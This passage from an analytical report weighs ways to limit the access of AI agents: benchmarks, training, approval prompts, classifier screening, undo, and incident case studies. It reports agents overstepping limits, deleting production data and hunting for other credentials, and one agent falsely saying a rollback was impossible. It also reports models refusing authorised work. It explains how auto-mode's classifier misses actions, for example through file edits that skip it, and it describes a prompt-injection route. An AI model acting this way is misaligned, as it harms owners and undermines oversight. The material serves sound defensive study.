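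The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to prefer less powerful tools. Yang and colleagues added an instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same permission level after an error. The instruction reduced over-privileged choices, but its effect weakened as failures accumulated.

Parkinson and colleagues tested whether showing the agent how powerful each tool is also helps. They added a label to every tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and ran all 544 ToolPrivBench tasks on eight models. The labels did not change what the agent could do. On four larger models, they cut premature use of powerful tools by between half and about two thirds, for example from 18.6% to 5.7% on DeepSeek-v3.2. On two smaller Qwen models, the reduction was about a quarter. Labels giving each tool's typical response time produced no significant reduction on any model,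 so the effect of the privilege labels depended on their content.

However, the labels often only delayed escalation. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show the difference:

| Text added | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Task completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
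| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

In one of these tasks, the agent had to publish an article. With no added text, it tried one standard tool, received an error and switched to a powerful tool. With labels, it tried each of the three standard tools once before using the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, and the retry worked.

The instruction may succeed partly because it recommends retrying, which always works in ToolPrivBench. The tests don't cover cases where a standard tool stays broken for hours and the agent has to choose between waiting, asking someone and escalating.

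Agents that avoid powerful tools can also leave work unfinished. With no added text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in 7.9% of tasks but completed only 19.9%. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That's a safe response when a powerful tool could do serious damage, but here one more attempt would have completed the task. On Llama-3.1-8B, labels cut the use of powerful tools from 12.9% to 3.9%, but completion fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, and the agent often called tools that didn't exist.

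### Training agents to use less power

Supporters of training want agents to choose less powerful tools by default, so that restraint doesn't depend on each user writing the right instruction. Existing safety training doesn't reliably produce this behaviour. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from choosing a less powerful tool for a legitimate one. AgentAlign cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score on a separate safety benchmark from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

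They therefore trained three small Qwen models specifically to choose less powerful tools. The models first learned from 1,994 examples of good behaviour, then practised on new tasks and received a score for each attempt:

| What the agent did | Base score |
|---|---|
| Completed the task with standard tools only | 1 |
| Tried every standard tool before using a powerful one | 0.3 |
| Used a powerful tool before trying every standard one | −1 |
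| Anything else, such as failing without escalating | 0.1 |

After training, Qwen3-8B made over-privileged choices in 27.0% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 64.9% in the main test. The rate was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of it that reasons at length before acting. The models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

This is a large improvement, but the practice tasks used the same pattern of errors as the benchmark, so the models may have partly learned that a second attempt works. The scoring also rewards an agent more for eventually using a powerful tool (0.3) than for stopping without one (0.1). That could teach an agent to delay escalation when its owner would prefer it to ask for help.

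*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* describes a more detailed method, used to train a model of similar size to work in a command line and with MCP tools. The method scores each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and making lasting changes. Each task has an allowance for each kind, and the penalty depends on the excess over that allowance, max(used − allowed, 0).

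Suppose a task allows 0.4 for changing data and nothing for reading secrets. An agent that uses 0.3 for changing data and 0.2 for reading secrets has an excess of 0 on data and 0.2 on secrets. The unused 0.1 on data doesn't offset the excess on secrets. The score also includes actions that the software blocked, so a failed attempt can still be penalized.

On the researchers' own test tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. Most of this gain came from finishing more tasks. The trained model had 988 more safe successes than the original, but only 109 fewer successes that involved excess authority. The researchers trained three versions and selected the best, which reached 97.6% on a smaller set of tasks, while the other two reached about 86%.

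The improvement barely carried over to ToolPrivBench. With the default prompt, the trained model made over-privileged choices in 45.0% of tasks, compared with 45.2% before training. Training it on 400 more practice tasks, half of them modelled on the benchmark's style, lowered the rate to 38.1%, or 26.7% with an instruction to use less privilege. Training can evidently change how an agent chooses tools, but the change may not extend to situations unlike the practice tasks.

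Both studies trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Most companies that use agents can't retrain the underlying model. They can write instructions and label tools, but otherwise depend on the developer to train the model to choose less powerful tools.

### Why better choices don't replace limits

An agent's behaviour also depends heavily on the software around the model. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding products on ordinary tasks, running each product on several models. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing an old-looking file with the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four products deleted the file.

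Across 500 such tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond what the user had authorised in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which is more inclined to ask before continuing. Despite this caution, OpenHands completed slightly more tasks with the models tested in both. The violation rates are approximate, because human reviewers confirmed only 76% of a sample of violations flagged by the automatic scoring, and the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out. But the gap is too large for these limitations to explain. Even a well-trained model could overstep in a product that lets it continue without asking.

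Nearly all the evidence on tool choice comes from simulations with interchangeable tools and scripted errors. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may show more restraint. In the tests, models such as GPT-5.2 already did much better than the small open ones, but the results don't establish that restraint improves automatically with general ability.

An agent that chooses tools well on average can still cause a rare disaster. GPT-5.2, when given labels and the instruction, never used a powerful tool prematurely in 544 tasks. But when an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 0.55%. At that rate, an agent doing 1,000 similar tasks a month would make five or six such choices a month. Even if the chance of a destructive act were only 1 in 10,000 per task, the chance of at least one in 10,000 tasks would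 be 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. An agent's good record also gives no protection if someone steals its credentials.

The researchers mostly conclude that permissions still need to be enforced outside the model. Parkinson and colleagues describe visible privilege as "a cheap complement to enforcement rather than a substitute". Li and colleagues found that models often exceeded limits they had just read in a skill's documentation, and conclude that software outside the model must enforce such limits. The researchers who trained the command-line agent also recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes.

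Enforcement can't make an agent carry out an authorised request. *SudoBench* pairs authorised requests with unauthorised ones, and models with full information about who was asking and what they were allowed to do handled both correctly in 49% of pairs. A perfect check that blocked every unauthorised action would have raised this only to 63%, because the models still failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests. When they gave a reason, they most often said the material was sensitive, even though the user had permission to use it. Owners can't fix these failures by adjusting an agent's permissions, so developers need to train agents both to use the access a task requires and to avoid using the rest.

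## The view that broad access is acceptable with approvals and undo

Many developers and platform companies accept broad access because an agent that keeps running into narrow permissions wastes its owner's time, just as one that refuses authorised work does. They argue that an agent is useful because it can do whatever a job turns out to require, and that owners should focus on confirming dangerous steps and making mistakes easy to undo.

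Interruptions can cancel much of the benefit of using an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which a model, instead of the user, approves most actions. Team and enterprise customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests, though some of them may have been more productive to begin with.

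Railway drew a similar lesson from the PocketOS deletion. Abdelwahab sums up its approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". On this view, the worst flaw was that the deletion took effect immediately, with no way to cancel it.

### Approval prompts and the 93% figure

Claude Code asks for approval before running most commands, and users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

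A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all prompts. The risk depends on how often people approve the dangerous ones, and the 93% figure doesn't separate those from the rest. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts, though they may reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach.

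Anthropic later measured how often people refuse dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Repetition explains only part of the problem, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. The testers may have been less careful than usual, since they were in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts with its own screening feature.

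Some approval prompts give users too little information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

People do better when prompts describe the consequences in plain language, but they still approve many actions that go beyond the agent's task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. Only 21% of these participants let the assistant announce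 their trip publicly, but 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

Another group in the study first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, so they received 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 in the first group. Yet they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. The groups didn't see identical sets of prompts, but the result suggests that giving people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee they will read them carefully.

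Evidence from longer periods suggests that attention declines. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the change. Reviewing finished code is also a different task from answering a permission prompt. But in a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

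Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

### Using a model to screen actions

Auto mode replaces most prompts with automated checks. It sorts each action into one of three groups:

1. **Reading and searching:** these go ahead without further checks.
2. **Editing files inside the project:** these also go ahead, because users can review the changes in version control.
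3. **Everything else:** a classifier, which is a language model with instructions for spotting dangerous actions, checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision. If it flags the action, it examines the same information again, reasoning step by step. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. This makes it less likely to approve an action because of the agent's arguments or an instruction planted in a web page.

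When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. For example, auto mode should stop an agent from searching configuration files for another token after a login error, which is close to what the PocketOS agent did.

Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the feature:

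| Test | After the quick check | After both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | 8.5% of harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

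Vague requests caused far more misses in an independent test from April 2026. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs when other people's jobs were listed alongside them. Auto mode allowed 115 of the agent's 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. Of these, 51 were file edits that never reached the classifier. The classifier might block a command to cancel someone else's job, but the agent could get the same result by deleting that job from a file inside the project.

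Even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose borderline cases. Their results provide little evidence of how often auto mode fails in everyday work, but they show that screening is weakest when the user hasn't made clear what the agent may act on.

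Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It would have let 116 through, while the testers approved 910. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

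The results on prompt injection are harder to credit to auto mode. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all the resistance.

Auto mode became the default on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans in August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the changes where broad access can do the most damage.

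Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He describes an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to use a second package to download needed files, and the second package steals the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

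### Making mistakes reversible

Because both people and classifiers miss dangerous actions, supporters of broad access also want to limit the damage a missed action can do. The six cyber security agencies reject broad access, but they also tell organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency, in a passage quoted by ASIS, an association for security professionals.

After the PocketOS incident, for example, Railway began waiting 48 hours before deleting a volume, and customers can cancel the deletion during that time. Railway's *Changelog #0288* explains that the delay should prevent a runaway script or an overeager agent from wiping out data with one request. Railway also delays deletion of the volume's backups.

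Customers can also stage changes on Railway, which collects the proposed changes, shows what they would alter, and applies them only after the customer confirms. Railway offered this before the incident, but the PocketOS agent bypassed it by sending its request directly to the API. The new delay also applies to API requests, so it takes effect even when an agent skips staging.

The delay helps only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours end at 6 p.m. on Sunday. Customers would probably report a missing booking database before then, but the company might not notice the loss of an archive it opens once a year.

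Owners can also take snapshots, which are copies of a system's state at one moment. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking one before every destructive action, such as overwriting a file or changing a database. If an agent deletes a database at 5 p.m., restoring a snapshot from just before the deletion loses almost no changes, while restoring a backup from the previous midnight loses 17 hours of them.

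Backups should be at another site and under separate credentials. If one key can delete both the database and its backups, an agent with that key can leave the company with nothing to restore. The company can avoid this by having a separate service make the backups, using an account whose credentials the agent can't reach. It also needs to practise restoring the backups, because an untested one may be incomplete.

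An isolated sandbox also limits the damage an agent can do. The agent can have full control and delete anything inside it, because the owner can create a new sandbox. This works only if the sandbox holds no production keys and the agent can't reach any from inside it. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but demanding to maintain, because each new ability needs configuration and many tasks need network access, which weakens the isolation.

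*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that combines a sandbox, snapshots and automated approval. The paper starts from the problem that the same command can do different things in different projects. For example, "make clean" normally removes temporary files, but a project's settings can make it delete the source code too.

Caper takes a snapshot, runs the command in a sandbox without internet access, and records what happens. A language model then compares the effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

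On a benchmark of 682 risky coding tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval at all. A second test hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of those dangerous tasks with Caper and 62.7% with auto mode, and Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Auto mode used an OpenAI model as its classifier in these tests, so Anthropic's own version might do better. The tests also didn't cover attackers who write code that behaves well until it leaves the sandbox.

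Undo did much worse when it came after the fact. Wu and colleagues tested another system, YoloFS, which shows the agent what each command changed and lets it reverse the change. Harm occurred in 21.2% of the 682 tasks, slightly more often than with no approval. The difference is small enough to be chance, but undo clearly didn't reduce the harm. One reason is that restoring files doesn't take back a password the agent has already sent to someone.

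### Harms that cannot be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides agents' actions into those that change nothing in the outside world, those that another action can reverse, and those that can't be reversed at an acceptable cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines an action as reversible within a budget *k* if undoing it would cost at most *k*, even in the worst case. If undoing it could cost more, the agent should ask a person before acting.

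Suppose a hotel can manage without its booking system for two hours. Restoring deleted bookings from a recent snapshot in one hour would keep the outage within that limit, but reconstructing them from emails and payment records over 30 hours would far exceed it. PocketOS did eventually recover, but only after days of disruption.

Other harms leave something behind however much the owner spends:

| Harm | What the owner can do | What may remain |
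|---|---|---|
| Deleted volume with a surviving backup | Restore the backup | Lost time and any changes made since the backup |
| Deleted volume and backups | Rebuild the data from other records | Permanent gaps |
| Leaked API key | Cancel and replace the key | Anything a thief copied or changed before then |
| Leaked customer data | Warn the customers | Copies that the owner can't delete |
| Message sent to the wrong person | Send a correction | The recipient's knowledge of its contents |
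| Mistaken payment | Ask the bank or recipient to return it | The loss, if they refuse or the money is gone |

Research on undo has concentrated on the easier cases. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a bad decision. Some of these could only correct the agent's stored information, and systems that could reverse external effects such as payments were rarer still. *Parallax* acknowledges that its snapshots can't recall emails, published messages or requests to other companies, and recommends human approval for external actions that can't be reversed.

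A sensible version of this view would therefore require approval only for irreversible steps. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and only two are irreversible, the user would answer two prompts instead of 200. Those two prompts would also have to explain the consequences clearly, since the paid testers did badly even early in their sessions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show whether the user could reverse the action.

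But approvals and undo offer little protection against someone who steals an agent's credentials. Approval prompts and classifiers like Claude Code's run in the software around the agent, so a thief who sends a stolen token straight to the service bypasses them. Railway's 48-hour delay would still apply if the thief tried to delete a volume, but it wouldn't prevent the thief from copying customer records, as the thieves with Drift's tokens did.

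Even for deletions, undo requires some limits on access. An agent that can delete backups, or shorten the waiting period before a deletion, can make a reversible mistake permanent. Owners who give an agent broad access to everything else still have to withhold those permissions.

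## Would narrower access have prevented the known incidents?

The table compares what each of the five remedies would have changed in the same incidents if whoever controlled the access had applied it competently beforehand and changed nothing else. "Would have prevented" means the main loss would not have occurred, and "would have limited" means it would have been smaller or shorter. In the GitHub case, the loss is the leak the researchers staged.

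| Incident | Least privilege | Just-in-time access | Managed identity | Training to use less power | Approvals and undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Would have prevented | Unknown | Would not have helped | Unknown | Would have limited |
| Kiro | Would have prevented | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| PocketOS | Would have prevented | Would have prevented | Would not have helped | Unknown | Would have limited |
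| GitHub MCP | Would have prevented | Would have prevented | Would not have helped | Unknown | Unknown |
| Salesloft Drift | Would have limited | Unknown | Would have limited | Would not have helped | Would not have helped |

Least privilege does best in the table, but the comparison is biased towards it. In hindsight, it is easy to describe a permission that excludes the command that destroyed the data, but an administrator has to choose permissions before anything has gone wrong. These cases also became well known partly because the access was so broad, so they can't show what share of all agent failures narrower access would prevent. The table leaves out the legitimate work that each remedy would have blocked.

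### The contested cells

Whether least privilege would have prevented the PocketOS deletion depends on which access is narrowed. A narrower Railway token might still have been able to delete the volume, because Railway, unlike the large cloud platforms, doesn't limit tokens to particular operations, according to the security company Mondoo. But the agent was working in staging and needed no production credential. Keeping the token out of the files the agent could read would have prevented the deletion. A token that expired after a single domain change would also have prevented it, unless the agent had found the token while that change was under way.

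For Kiro, the same cell relies on Amazon's explanation that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If that was the problem, the expected permissions should have been safe. But outsiders don't know what job Kiro was doing. If the job required permission to delete the environment, least privilege would have left that permission in place. The rest of the row is unknown for similar reasons. A separate identity would have stopped Kiro from inheriting the engineer's access, but somebody would still have had to choose its permissions. A second reviewer might have objected to the deletion or approved it.

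Only Replit could have applied least privilege, because its customers had no way to separate the two databases. Just-in-time access is harder to judge. Building the app routinely involved changing tables, and without Lemkin's full prompts, nobody can tell whether a program that issued permissions would have refused because of the code freeze. The entry for undo is an observation because the rollback did work, though it would have happened sooner if the agent had not told Lemkin that it was impossible.

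The GitHub case shows a weakness in fixed permissions. Invariant Labs recommend limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, but add that token permissions often restrict useful work. A user who wants help with both public and private code will probably give the agent a token that covers both, which would allow the leak again. As an alternative, Invariant Labs propose limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule their own product enforces. The rule would have stopped the agent when it moved from the public repository to a private one, but every repository would still be available in later sessions. It would also stop an agent from copying code between repositories when the user wants it to.

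The table marks training as unknown in four rows because the studies used simulated tools. After an error, the PocketOS agent searched for another credential, which closely resembles the escalation that Yang and colleagues measured. But their instruction to retry before escalating would not have fixed a mismatched credential. The safe course was to stop and ask, which their tests hardly reward.

### Two companies, one set of stolen tokens

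The Drift theft comes closest to a natural experiment, because the thieves tried stolen tokens against two security companies with different defences. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that the thieves failed at Okta and succeeded at Zscaler.

Okta had set its Salesforce account to accept requests only from approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this the most important control in preventing the breach. The restriction limited where the token worked, not what it allowed, so a survey of token scopes would have missed it. Okta reports that it also escaped a similar theft of tokens from Gainsight, another sales application, that autumn (Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*). Okta sells identity products and has a reason to advertise its success, but its logs recorded the refused attempts, which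 is much better evidence than a general claim to be secure.

David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that setting up the control can take days or weeks of testing, and many services don't offer it. It also does little to stop an agent that misuses a credential from its usual machine, as happened at PocketOS.

Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but left the token active and planned to retire it at the end of August. In the meantime, the thieves used it to take customers' names, contact details and the text of some support cases. Salesforce alerted Zscaler a week after the theft ended, so cancelling the token then made little difference. Closing the connection in July would have prevented the theft from Zscaler, however broad the token's scope. Managing an identity through to retirement has this benefit, but it would not have helped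 companies still using Drift, which is why the table entry is "would have limited".

Bradbury suspects that a single script collected the data from all the victims. If so, exporting one company's data may have taken only minutes, and a token that expired after an hour would have lasted long enough. Just-in-time access is therefore marked unknown for Drift, even though the campaign lasted at least ten days.

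### Was the credential or the agent to blame?

Amazon said it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" in the Kiro outage, according to The Decoder, because the same fault could occur with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error, but replied that no person did. Docker, which sells software for running programs in isolation, objected to the label "user error". It argued that AWS had made a structural decision to give an agent a human operator's permissions in a system where the safeguard for humans was a colleague asking "are you sure?"

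These positions are compatible because the deletion required both the credential and the agent's choice to use it. People who call one of these "the cause" are mostly expressing a view about who should make changes.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, adds a third candidate. Writing for Prisma, which makes database software, Madden describes such disasters as "tool failures" and argues that people ought to be able to delegate database work to an agent safely. A simple formula can hold all three:

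Expected lasting losses = N × a × p × r

Here N is the number of tasks, a is the chance that the agent attempts a destructive action during a task, p is the chance that its permissions allow the action, and r is the chance that nobody can reverse it in time.

Suppose engineers attempt a destructive mistake once in 10,000 tasks and agents once in 1,000. Both use the same role, which lets half of the attempts through, and nobody can reverse the damage. Over 10,000 tasks each, the engineers would cause 0.5 losses on average and the agents 5. Amazon's argument establishes that the role lets through the same share of attempts from both, since it doesn't distinguish between them. But the argument doesn't establish how often each attempts a destructive mistake, so a role that did no harm for years when engineers used it could become dangerous once agents did.

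Some of the evidence that an agent may differ from a person comes from Amazon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We may be flying blind'*, describes research by AWS scientists on agents that reason for too long without checking the system they are working on. Their assumptions about its state become inaccurate, and they issue commands based on those assumptions. This failure depends on how agents work, which makes "coincidence" a less convincing account of the Kiro outage, although the research did not investigate that outage and people also act on outdated assumptions. Abdelwahab makes a similar comparison for Railway, saying that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse, though Railway had its own reasons to direct attention to the agent.

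The remedies act on different terms. Training lowers a, least privilege and just-in-time access lower p, and undo lowers r. An approval prompt lowers the chance that an attempt goes ahead, if the person reads it. Removing the permission for a particular action can reduce p to zero, which protects against a tired engineer or a thief as well as an agent. Testing cannot establish that a is zero, however well the agent behaves. But if the job requires the dangerous permission, p has to stay high for that action, and the agent's owner has to rely on better choices and on ways to reverse bad ones.

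In some incidents, the agent's permissions play no part. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon reviewed a series of outages on its shopping site in March and said that only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Removing all of the agent's write access would not have prevented the outage, because the engineer made the change.

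*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators avoid choosing a single cause, and traces an incident through three kinds of factor. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors include the agent's task and tools, and the paper gives excessive tool access as an example. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did with its inputs, such as a poor decision, though the term doesn't imply that a model thinks like a person. Amazon's public statement deals only with Kiro's access role, which is a contextual factor under this scheme. Kiro's choice to delete the environment may have been a cognitive error.

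### The 76% and 17% figures

The most quoted statistic on the benefit of narrower access comes from Teleport, a company that sells identity and access products. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) reports that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had experienced an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that gave AI only the access its tasks needed. It also reports that 70% gave AI systems more access than a person would get for the same work (51% slightly more and 19% significantly more).

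Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 security and infrastructure leaders by telephone for the Teleport survey in December 2025. Their organisations had from 500 to more than 10,000 employees and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, the respondents were in the United States. The survey covered "AI in infrastructure", which includes chat tools and incident detection as well as agents.

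"Incident" is a broad category here too. Teleport's 59% combines the 35% of respondents who reported a confirmed incident with the 24% who suspected one but couldn't prove it. The 76% and 17% appear to use the same combined measure.

The published report contains neither the full questions nor the sizes of the two groups. If the over-privileged group was the 70% whose AI had more access than a person, the overall incident rate should be 0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17%, or about 58%, which is close to the reported 59%. So "over-privileged" may have meant "more access than a person would get" rather than "more access than the task needs". These are different because a monitoring system may need to read more servers than any one engineer does, while an agent with exactly an administrator's permissions may have far more than it needs.

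On that reading, about 62 organisations had narrow access, and 10 or 11 of them reported an incident. The true rate for such organisations could plausibly be from 9% to 28%, still far below 76%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The harder problem is that organisations with narrow access probably differ from the others in many other ways.

Organisations that grant less access may simply use AI less. If access had no effect and every AI task carried the same small risk, and 17% of light users had at least one incident, then 76% of organisations with 7.7 times as many tasks would have one (1 − 0.83^7.7 ≈ 0.76). A company that runs AI throughout its systems could easily have several times as many tasks as one that is still experimenting, and would probably also have granted more access.

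The respondents' answers may also depend on whether their company had already had an incident. After an incident, a company examines the permissions involved and often finds that they were too broad. A company that has had no incident has less reason to look, and its security chief may honestly describe the same permissions as appropriate. Companies with incidents would then report over-privilege more often even if their permissions were no broader than those of other companies.

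Another result in the survey shows why such figures don't establish cause and effect. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had a 72% incident rate, compared with 33% for the rest. Pitts (2026), in *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog, suggests that confident organisations are more likely to have deployed complex agents without properly securing them. This explanation is reasonable and could also account for part of the access result. Incident rates also varied by industry, from 84% in financial services to 36% in media and entertainment. The report compares access, confidence and industry one at a time and doesn't publish an analysis that separates their effects.

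Summaries of the survey state its finding more strongly than the survey does. The survey calls access the most predictive factor it found, which is a correlation. The headline of the press release from Teleport (2026) says over-privileged systems "drive" the higher rate, and Pitts writes that least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x". InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) describes 4.5 times as many incidents, but the survey counted organisations with at least one incident, real or suspected, not the number of incidents.

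InfoQ also cites a survey by Lumos, another identity company, in which 55% of organisations named excessive privilege as a contributing factor in identity-related incidents. This survey is more relevant because it covered causes, but the answers are still the respondents' own judgements, and the incidents were not specific to AI. The five cases show how scoping could prevent incidents, and it may well prevent a large share of them, but neither survey can be used to measure the size of the effect.

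### Evidence that would settle the matter

Comparing the same organisations before and after they narrow their agents' access would be a better test of whether narrower access prevents incidents. This comparison could still mislead, because companies often tighten permissions just after a bad incident, when their incident rate would probably have fallen anyway. A company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which teams to restrict first and comparing them with the teams not yet restricted.

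Serious incidents are so rare that it is difficult to test whether narrower access prevents them. If 2% of teams had one in six months and narrower access halved that, researchers would need about 2,300 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many, so several would have to pool their results. They could learn faster by also counting near misses, which are destructive requests that the new permissions blocked but the old ones would have allowed. Near misses are direct evidence of what narrower access stopped, although a person would have to check which requests were really harmful.

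A trial also has to count failed tasks, since a company could eliminate incidents by removing all its agents' permissions. It needs the same measures as a test of just-in-time grants, including wrongly refused access and waiting time, and it should also check what agents do during a run. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* classes a run as over-privileged if the agent exceeded the task's limits, even when its answer is correct. A trial that checked only outcomes would miss those runs until one of them did damage.

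Incident reports could provide wider evidence, but most public ones leave out the credential. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) names the model and the code editor and attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task", but doesn't mention that an account-wide token was involved. A researcher counting causes from such summaries would classify PocketOS as a model mistake.

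Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports list the actions and services each tool makes available, and that developers record how the agent obtained access, such as from the user or by creating its own account. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to propose a similar scheme for reporting attacks on agents. It recommends that reports include the identity behind each tool call and separate the tools an agent could have used from those it did use. That comparison would show unused access as well as the access that caused harm. The gap can be large. Android apps, for example, often request more permissions than they use.

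Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months in the systems it covers, but doesn't specify which fields to record for tool calls or delegation. The Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only when there has been harm, so a company that finds a dangerous credential before it causes harm doesn't have to report it under that rule.

Companies also have reasons to keep such details private. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a system just to force its owner to disclose confidential information in the resulting report. They suggest that reports use broad categories instead of narrative descriptions. A report could state whether a credential covered one resource, one project or a whole account, whether it could delete data, when it was due to expire, and how the agent got it, all without revealing the key itself.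 The same facts about Kiro's credential, together with its assigned task, would fill in most of the unknown cells in its row.

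## Does accumulated access make an AI system critical?

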